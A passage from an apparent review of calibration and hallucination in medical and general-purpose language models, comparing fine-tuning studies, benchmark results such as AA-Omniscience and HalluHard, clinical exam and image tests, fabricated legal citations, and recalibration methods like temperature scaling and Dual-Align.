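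Training on free-text answers did not improve multiple-choice accuracy on question sets that the models had not trained on. It raised two scores for free-text answers in all four models, including ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. METEOR, another measure of similarity to the reference, fell for three of the four. Neither ROUGE-L nor METEOR shows whether the medical content became more accurate, because an answer can match the reference more closely by having a similar length and style.

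Overlap between training and test questions can also exaggerate the gains. Multiple-choice training raised Llama 2 7B's scores on new question sets, but many of the test questions resembled ones in the training data. Subramanian and colleagues checked by hand and found that these similar examples could explain about 60% of the improvement. PMC-LLaMA had been trained on two of the free-text sets used to test it and scored exceptionally well on one of them.

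Knowledge remained limited after the training. On a sample of 131 questions that required only recall, Llama 2 7B improved from 47% to 51%, or about five more correct answers. Trivia experiments by Gekhman and colleagues showed that training on facts new to a model can also damage its use of facts it already knew, so a model could get worse on some questions even if its average score rose slightly.

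### Medical and general models from the same base

A better comparison is between a medical model and a general assistant that share a base model. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) tested two such pairs in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. They treat the medical models Aloe-Alpha and Aloe-Beta as fine-tuned versions of the Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B base models, and compare each with the Instruct model built from the same base. The third medical model, MediPhi, started from the Phi-3.5 assistant because Microsoft did not release a base version of Phi-3.5.

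Each medical model had a higher average score across ten medical tests than the general assistant, by 3.0 points for Llama, 1.9 for Qwen and 0.5 for Phi. However, six of the tests are MMLU subjects with only 11 to 31 questions each, judging by the published percentages, so one question on medical genetics moves the average by almost a point. The other four tests appear to have 500 questions each.

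One of those four, BioRED, asks about relations between things such as genes and diseases in research abstracts. The other three, CareQA, MedMCQA and MedQA, are sets of medical questions, two of them from exams. Averaging these three separately from BioRED gives a different picture:

| Model | BioRED | Average of the three question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 80.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 60.9% |
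| Aloe-Alpha (medical) | 91.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 79.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 87.4% | 62.4% |
| Aloe-Beta (medical) | 92.4% | 64.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Instruct | 87.6% | 61.5% |
| MediPhi (medical) | 91.4% | 59.5% |

All three medical models did better than the general assistant on BioRED, a specialised text-analysis task. On the medical questions, the average difference was +0.1 points for Llama, +2.4 for Qwen and −1.9 for Phi, and with about 1,500 questions, differences of around 2 points could be due to chance. Aloe-Alpha was 5 points worse than Llama 3 Instruct on MedQA but 2 to 3 points better on the other two sets, so the Llama average barely changed. Medical training seems to have helped much more reliably with BioRED than with medical questions.

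Aloe-Alpha also did worse than Llama 3 Instruct on free text. Its average score on ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, was 0.24, compared with 0.32 for Llama 3 Instruct. Its base model also scored 0.24. Tanwar and colleagues describe these scores as a sign of generation quality, including factual consistency, but a sentence with a wrong dose can still score well if its other words match the reference answer. They did not measure calibration.

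#### The same weights with a different prompt

One of Tanwar and colleagues' other experiments gives an unusually clear example of how a prompt can change the result. They define a "tuning vector" as the difference between the weights of the fine-tuned model and those of its starting model:

$$\mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

They then subtract this vector from the fine-tuned model and test the resulting model with the same prompts they used for the fine-tuned model. Average accuracy for Aloe-Alpha falls from 72.4% to 25.3%, which they take as evidence that the vector is important for performance.

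But the subtraction gives

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} - \mathcal{T} = \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

which is just the original Llama 3 base model. Elsewhere in the paper, that base model scores 69.5% on the same tests. If the researchers subtracted the whole vector, as their formula implies, the same weights scored 44 points lower in one experiment than in the other. The prompt is the most likely reason. Only 55% of the replies after the subtraction had a valid answer format, compared with 95% for the base model in its own test.

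With Qwen and Phi, the results after subtraction were within a point of the starting models' scores, so not every base model is this sensitive. But someone who saw only the 25% figure could conclude that medical fine-tuning nearly tripled accuracy, when the gain is 3 points with a more suitable prompt.

Medical models can be sensitive to formatting too. When the prompt told the models to put their reasoning between special markers, Qwen2.5 Instruct did so in 99% of its replies and Aloe-Beta in fewer than 1%, although all of Aloe-Beta's answers were in a valid format. A grader that rejected replies without the markers would have given Aloe-Beta a score near zero, even though it was the more accurate model.

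### A medical model that is more confident and less accurate

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the accuracy and calibration of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and UltraMedical, which they describe as a medically fine-tuned version of the Llama model. They wrote two tests based on notes from patients' records. In one, the model chooses which of five definitions fits a medical term in the note, and the wrong options define similar terms. In the other, the model decides whether a term is jargon in its context, and half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no".

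| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (95% interval) | UltraMedical (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a term | 1,495 | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The intervals for understanding overlap, so that difference may be due to chance, but the difference in identifying jargon is too large for chance to explain. In 565 cases, exactly one of the models was right, and UltraMedical called the term jargon in 563 of them. The two models may therefore rank terms similarly, with UltraMedical having a lower threshold for answering "jargon". Comparing their AUROCs would test this.

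This test's labels are also open to dispute. Both the "jargon" and the "non-jargon" terms come from a dataset in which experts marked words that a person with little education would find difficult. Keng and Sun then used software to relabel a term as non-jargon if its medical definition was close to an everyday one. Yet their prompt defined jargon as terminology that a layperson is unlikely to understand. When UltraMedical classified "non-jargon" terms as jargon, its answers matched the experts' original judgement, so some of its apparent errors may be correct.

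Calibration differed more clearly. On both tests, the reliability diagram for Llama 3.1 Instruct is closer to the diagonal, while UltraMedical's accuracy is well below its confidence in the higher-confidence bins. The result from the test of understanding terms is more convincing because it does not depend on the disputed jargon labels. On the jargon test, UltraMedical was also more confident in the mistakes that only it made than Instruct was in the mistakes that only Instruct made. The average gap between the logits of the two options was 3.04 when only UltraMedical was wrong and 1.64 when only Instruct was wrong, which correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

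#### What changed inside UltraMedical

To look for the source of the overconfidence, Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from its components. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The logits for the answer options are a sum over these components:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j\,(U_Y \cdot C_j)$$

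Here $C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U_Y$ converts it into a score for each option, and $w_j$ is a weight, normally 1. Researchers can answer the questions using only a single component's contribution to measure how accurate it would be alone.

The components that worked best were largely the same in both models. For understanding terms, the two models' rankings of components had a correlation of 0.72, on a measure that gives more weight to the top ranks. Switching off the top 20 components reduced either model to chance on that test, and it made little difference which model's ranking was used to choose them. This is evidence that medical fine-tuning did not move the model's knowledge of terms to different components.

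Keng and Sun then kept both models fixed and trained only the weights $w_j$ on example questions. UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while Instruct's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. Most of the change in UltraMedical came from two components that favoured the answer "jargon", whose weights fell almost to zero. Keng and Sun conclude that medical training overemphasised components that already existed in the general model.

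That explanation fits the jargon test, but it accounts less fully for the results on understanding terms, where UltraMedical was also overconfident and reweighting barely changed its accuracy. The method measures only direct effects on the output. A component can also influence the answer indirectly by changing the input to later components, and medical training might have reorganised those indirect effects.

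Keng and Sun acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of medical text because the models differed in training data and procedure. They tried to train a controlled version but could not produce one of comparable quality. Their results show that one medical training recipe was associated with greater overconfidence, but general fine-tuning of the same length and type might have had a similar effect.

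### Confidence in answers about medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, report a larger difference for models that answer questions about medical images. They asked four models to answer 1,179 closed-ended questions and state their confidence, then tried a method for correcting the stated confidence.

| Model | Field | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
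|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Molmo | General | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

Du, Wang and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. This is weak evidence, because the two models have different origins and the paper does not tabulate their accuracy. If LLaVA-Med was less accurate than Molmo to begin with, it would have a higher ECE even if both stated the same confidence. LLaVA-NeXT is probably a closer comparison, because both it and LLaVA-Med include a version of the language model Mistral 7B. The gap in ECE between those two is 0.12, compared with 0.17 between LLaVA-Med and Molmo.

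MedVLM-R1 is also a medical model, yet it had the lowest ECE of the four, so the pattern does not hold for every medical model. It was trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, which suggests that the training method may matter more than the field, but one model of each type is too few to tell.

Discrimination was poor in every field. Before correction, both medical models had an AUROC of about 0.5, so their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The general models did only slightly better.

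The correction works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question and states its confidence, after a warning that it will be punished for a confident wrong answer.
2. A second prompt challenges the answer, and the model replies.
3. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, reads the question, the answer, the stated confidence and the reply to the challenge, and gives a new confidence.

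The warning alone barely helped LLaVA-Med, whose ECE fell only to 0.425. Almost all the improvement came with the challenge and the second model. But the final confidence comes from this second model, which receives only text. It can detect that an explanation is inconsistent, or that the first model backed down, but it can't check whether a scan shows a tumour. LLaVA-Med's AUROC of 0.551 after correction is consistent with this limit. The method made its confidence much less exaggerated, but only slightly more useful for deciding which answers to check.

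### A medical model that became underconfident

Medical training can also leave a model with too little confidence. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral Nemo, a general assistant, to find clinical features in notes written by medical students. For example, it had to find the words recording that an asthma inhaler gave a patient no relief. Experts had marked the correct passages.

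The first phase of training was ordinary instruction tuning, which taught the model the task. The second phase added penalties for features that the model invented or missed. These penalties applied when the model's confidence was above a threshold, and they grew with that confidence. The researchers ran both phases with 100 notes and again with 700.

On a test set containing 20,360 features, the original assistant produced 3,081 false features even with worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary instruction tuning on 100 notes brought most of the reduction, lowering the number to 465, and both phases on 700 notes lowered it to 311. All the models used the same software to check extracted text against the note, so it does not explain the differences between them.

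Calibration moved in the opposite direction during the second phase. In the run with 100 notes, over five passes through the data, the figures changed as follows:

| Measure | First pass | Fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of extraction (0 to 1) | 0.819 | 0.986 |
| Average confidence | about 0.84 | about 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.036 |

The model became almost perfect at the task, but its confidence did not rise to match. By the fifth pass, quality exceeded confidence by 0.146, which accounts for nearly all of the ECE. The Brier score still improved because it also improves with accuracy. For example, a model that was always right with a confidence of 0.84 would have a Brier score of only 0.026.

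Abumelha and colleagues suggest that the penalties may have been too restrictive, and they regard underconfidence as safer than overconfidence in medicine. That is reasonable for this task, since checking a correct extraction unnecessarily takes only a little time, whereas an unnoticed false extraction could affect a student's mark. But the paper gives no calibration figures for a model that continued ordinary fine-tuning without the penalties, so it can't show that they caused the underconfidence. The confidence score was also unusual, because the researchers adjusted it for length and added random noise to stop the values from bunching together.

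These results are evidence against a general claim that medical tuning causes overconfidence. But the task was narrow, with a known list of features for each of ten clinical cases, and the model could learn it almost completely. Errors are much easier to make in open-ended diagnosis, where an average confidence of 0.84 could be much too high.

### Inherited, added or reduced?

None of these six studies tests the full sequence of a base model, a general assistant built from it, and a medical model built from that assistant. The table shows which parts of the sequence each study covers.

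| Study | Base model | General assistant | Medical model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Yes | Not from the medical models' base | Yes | No |
| Tanwar and colleagues | Llama and Qwen only | Sibling for Llama and Qwen, parent for Phi | Yes | No |
| Keng and Sun | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Du, Wang and colleagues | No | Different lineage | Yes | Yes |
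| Abumelha and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Second phase of training only |

The best evidence for inherited overconfidence comes from combining two studies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that general post-training more than doubled the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. Keng and Sun found that UltraMedical was more overconfident than the post-trained Llama on questions about medical terms. If UltraMedical was built from that post-trained model, it probably inherited some overconfidence, and its medical training probably added more. The two amounts can't be compared because the studies used different questions.

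The clearest reduction is in the false features that Mistral Nemo extracted from clinical notes. The model became more faithful to the notes, but this does not imply that it would recall medical facts more accurately. The comparison of image models did not test the models that the medical ones were built from, so it establishes neither inheritance from those models nor an added effect of medical training.

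Keng and Sun's comparison would be the easiest to complete, because Meta has released the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Testing it on the same questions about medical terms would show how much of UltraMedical's overconfidence was already present before medical training. Testing a fourth model, fine-tuned from the same assistant as UltraMedical with a similar method but on non-medical text, would show whether the medical content mattered.

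## Released assistants tested on factual, clinical and legal questions

Companies seldom release the base models behind their commercial assistants, so outsiders cannot compare the models before and after post-training. Tests of the finished assistants can show how often users will get false answers and which assistants give the fewest, but not whether RLHF, instruction tuning, the pretraining text or a search tool is responsible. Most studies of open-weight assistants in medicine have the same limitation because they test only the post-trained versions.

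### More right answers and more wrong ones

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions about business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right, which also include those it declined or answered partly right.

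At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the model with the best net score. The published figures are Fable's accuracy, Carbon's hallucination rate and both net scores. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, with rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
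|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Per hundred questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

When a model stops declining questions, both its right and wrong answers can increase, because some of its guesses turn out to be right. If it used to decline 30 of 100 questions and now guesses at those 30 with a 20% chance of being right, it gains on average 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would show only the 6 added right answers, because it scores a declined question the same as a wrong answer.

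OpenAI's models have shown the same pattern. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a 2025 comparison on SimpleQA in which o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model. But o4-mini guessed far more often, and 75% of its answers were wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in April 2026, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong.

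A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model answers many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters.

A developer's next model may be less cautious than its earlier ones. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well because of their low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's because of their accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model had the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 69%. Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two dates are not directly comparable.

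Press reports can also muddle these rates. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although its rate was 11% and that of another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cited a later update of the benchmark. The 4.2% might be a new result, a mix-up with Argon's rate, or the share of *all* questions that Carbon got wrong, which is also between 4% and 5%.

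### Hallucination rates from the developers

Developers' own figures vary even more, because each depends on the prompts and on what the graders count. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The news site Aigazine reported later OpenAI figures of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so a newer model was not always more accurate.

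The 0.8% is a share of individual claims. Among whole replies from GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% contained at least one major error with web browsing and 10.9% without it (Creative Collaboration, 2026).

GPT-5.2 Thinking did far worse on HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a hallucination rate of 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search and 53.8% without. OpenAI's prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whereas HalluHard's questions require precise facts and sources. A hospital or law firm should probably expect rates closer to HalluHard's when it asks for references.

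OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used harder prompts than the earlier cards. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by its previous models, then checked whether each model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in normal use.

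This selection could also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each make errors in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. On conversations where users flagged an error by the first model, the second would look far better, even though neither is more accurate overall. If many of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, this effect may explain part of Astra's advantage. A random sample of conversations would avoid the problem, but it would need to be much larger to contain enough errors.

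Anthropic has tested how often its models correct a user's false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Creative Collaboration* reports that Opus 4.7 later scored 77.2%. Even the best of these models went along with about one false premise in five, on questions Anthropic had deliberately made harder than before.

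The same notes call Mythos Preview well calibrated on factual questions in many languages because it was wrong on 12.1% and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. These figures show that the model was cautious, but not that it was well calibrated, since it may have known the answers to many of the questions it declined.

### Stated confidence on medical exams

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing-exam questions from five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the models had to state their confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options. The table shows seven of the models.

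| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 50.6% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

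Omar and colleagues report that less accurate models were more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 and a *p*-value of 0.001. The published averages for the 12 models give a similar correlation, −0.43, but with so few models the *p*-value is about 0.17, so the trend is less certain than the reported *p*-value suggests. The reported value is probably much smaller because the analysis counted each model once per specialty, treating its five results as independent.

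Not all the models were overconfident. GPT-4o's average confidence was 11 percentage points below its accuracy, and Qwen2 72B's matched its accuracy almost exactly. But neither model's confidence would help a doctor much in deciding which answers to check. Qwen2 72B was only 2 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points, one of the largest. If its confidences roughly followed a bell curve, that gap and their spread imply an AUROC of only about 0.60.

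Newer models are more accurate, but they are not always better at expressing doubt. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six assistants 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model how certain it was, from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows the ECE each model would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence.

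| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its ECE was almost what it would have been with 100% confidence in every answer. GPT-5-nano had nearly the same ECE but was less accurate, so its average confidence must have been lower. All six ECEs look low partly because the models answered most questions correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

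Calibration also varied by subject, with ECE averaging 0.041 across the models for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was highest for skin conditions and lowest for social and preventive medicine, so difficulty may explain much of the difference. With 100 questions per subject, chance alone can produce an ECE of a few hundredths, more than enough to explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

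The prompt may have made these assistants look better calibrated than in an ordinary chat. Boie and colleagues put each answer into the second prompt and called it "the proposed answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less confident in an answer when it appears in the user's message than when it appears as their own. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" might therefore get a higher confidence score.

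### Medical images

Overconfidence is more severe when assistants answer questions about medical images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight general-purpose open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of such questions. They asked each question 20 times and used the agreement between replies as the measure of confidence. Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 percentage points.

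Larger models were no less overconfident. Between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and confidence from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at 30 points. Asking the models to reason first or warning them about overconfidence did not reliably help.

Platt scaling, a statistical correction, worked much better. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each confidence into a more realistic one. It reduced the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. It did not change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stayed the same. Byun and colleagues improved the AUROC by 5 points on average by adding a second signal, which estimates whether an answer depends on the image.

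A model's repeated answers sometimes give information that its stated confidence doesn't. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro got 74% of 94 quiz cases right. The median for the quiz website's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, was 59%. The table shows how well three kinds of confidence separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones.

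| Model | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 replies | AUROC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini's stated confidence predicted its errors little better than chance, but its answers varied more on cases it got wrong. A radiologist who asked it only once would not see that variation. Repetition gave no clear benefit for Claude or GPT-4o, and it multiplies the cost by 20. With only 94 cases, most of the differences within a row could be due to chance, though Gemini's is probably too large for that.

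### Calibrated but uninformative

An assistant can be well calibrated and still give its users almost no useful information, for example by attaching the same confidence to every answer.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a similar result in one of two assistants. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Jais, an Arabic-focused chat model, answered 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Mariya measured their token confidence, then fitted one temperature for each model and language.

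| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.386 | 0.068 | 8.7 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.486 | 0.035 | 10.9 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.242 | 0.042 | 3.4 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 0.579 |

Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. The temperatures were much higher than the 2.5 that worked for Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. Before the correction, Qwen's confidence was above 99% for 69% of its English answers, and about a third of those answers were wrong.

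After the correction, nearly all of Jais's confidence scores in Arabic were close to the accuracy expected from random guessing. The scores were well calibrated but barely distinguished one answer from another. Qwen's confidence was more useful in English. When Mariya kept only the 20% of its answers with the highest confidence, the error rate fell from 44% to 10%.

Mariya also tried conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. The sets reached that rate in every setting. But for Jais in Arabic they included 89% of the options on average, almost as many as the 90% a random selection would need to reach the same rate, so they would be of little use to a doctor.

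The Arabic and English questions came from different exams, so the results can't show that language caused the differences. Both models were small and ran at reduced numerical precision, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the best commercial assistants are.

### From exams to patients

Exam questions supply the relevant facts, offer a few options and have one agreed answer. A patient may leave out the most important symptom, and the right response may be to ask another question. High exam scores could therefore overstate how well an assistant would do in a clinic.

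*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions designed so that habitual reasoning leads to wrong answers. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Just over half the questions offer seeking more information as an option. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. In one answer, o1 recommended using a nonexistent forehead cuff to measure the blood pressure of a patient whose limbs could not be used for the reading.

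Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and measured the model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. The models were overconfident, especially the smaller ones. They link this to earlier evidence that language models lack metacognition, the ability to judge what one knows. Repeating a question did not expose the problem, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

The gap between doctors and assistants may be smaller now, since Kim and colleagues used models available in December 2024. Some questions may also have been ambiguous, because most of the five physicians got each of 20 questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 consistently gave the expected answer to nine of those 20 and consistently gave a wrong one to eight. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions were hard but sound, because they expect a flawed question to produce inconsistent answers. But a misleading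 question could also lead a model to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

OpenAI's HealthBench comes closer to ordinary use, because it grades free-text replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include a penalty for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria. GPT-5.5, which wrote the longest replies of the models OpenAI compared, fell from 57.2 to 51.8 after the adjustment. The score doesn't measure the percentage of statements that are true, the model's confidence, or what happens when patients act on its replies.

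### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

By June 2026, a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations that an AI made up, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one of them, the lawyers cited 15 cases that did not exist and received a penalty of more than $110,000.

The tracker shows that many false citations get past the lawyers who file them. More lawyers may be using assistants, and judges and opposing lawyers may be checking citations more carefully, so the eightfold rise doesn't show that assistants became less accurate. The tracker also doesn't count AI-assisted filings without errors, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

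Web search should make invented cases rarer, but it may leave a less obvious error. HalluHard separates citations to sources that do not exist from claims that the cited source does not support. The Decoder gives both rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's research questions:

| Type of error | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | 38.6% | 7.0% |
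| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

If legal questions follow the same pattern, a lawyer who checks only that each cited case exists would miss most of the remaining errors. She would also have to read each one to see whether the court decided what the assistant claims.

Such errors are now disqualifying on some benchmarks. Artificial Analysis compares each piece of legal work with the documents supplied for the task in its version of a test by Harvey, a legal AI company. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

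## Trials of methods that restore calibration and factuality

Fixing a fault in a model can also help identify its cause. If changing one part of training restores calibration, and comparable changes to other parts do not, that part probably contributed to the problem. This evidence is weaker when the fix simply lowers the model's confidence, because that helps any overconfident model, whatever caused the overconfidence.

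### The base model as a reference

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, and a hospital may have few that match its own cases. DACA, a 2025 method, uses unlabelled questions instead and relies on the base model, whose token confidence is usually well calibrated. It runs the base model and its assistant on the same questions and picks the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's. It uses only questions where both choose the same option. Where they disagree, the base model gives the assistant's answer a low probability, and matching that could make the assistant underconfident in answers that post-training had corrected.

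In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Dual-Align, which also uses cases where the pre-trained and post-trained models disagree. They first converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options, as if that layer were the last. When Llama 3.1 8B and its assistant version agreed on an answer, the two models' probabilities stayed close at every layer. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

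Dual-Align works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled question, find the layer at which the two models' probabilities diverge most suddenly.
2. From that layer to the last, record the logit $v^l$ of the option that the model chooses, and measure how evenly the logits are spread over the layers.
3. Find the temperature that best matches the assistant to the base model, both in its final probabilities and in this spread. The spread counts for more on questions where the models diverge more sharply.
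4. Divide the assistant's logits by that temperature from then on. The base model is no longer needed.

The measure of spread is an entropy:

$$\mathrm{ISE} = -\sum_{l} q^l \log q^l, \qquad q^l = \frac{e^{v^l}}{\sum_j e^{v^j}}.$$

Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30% of each question set and tested it on the rest. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions. The last column gives the result of ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers.

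| Assistant and test | ECE before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MedMCQA | 0.269 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MedMCQA | 0.371 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.069 |

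Accuracy stayed the same, as it always does with temperature scaling. The last column shows that a single temperature removed about nine-tenths of Llama's calibration error on MedMCQA, so post-training had mostly made that model's probabilities too sharp. Gemma kept an error of 0.05 to 0.07 even with the best available temperature, so sharpening probably doesn't explain all of its miscalibration.

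The Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, improves less. On MedMCQA, Dual-Align cut Llama's ECE by 72% but its Brier score by only 9%, from 0.564 to 0.516. Most of the remaining score reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, which adjusting the temperature can't fix.

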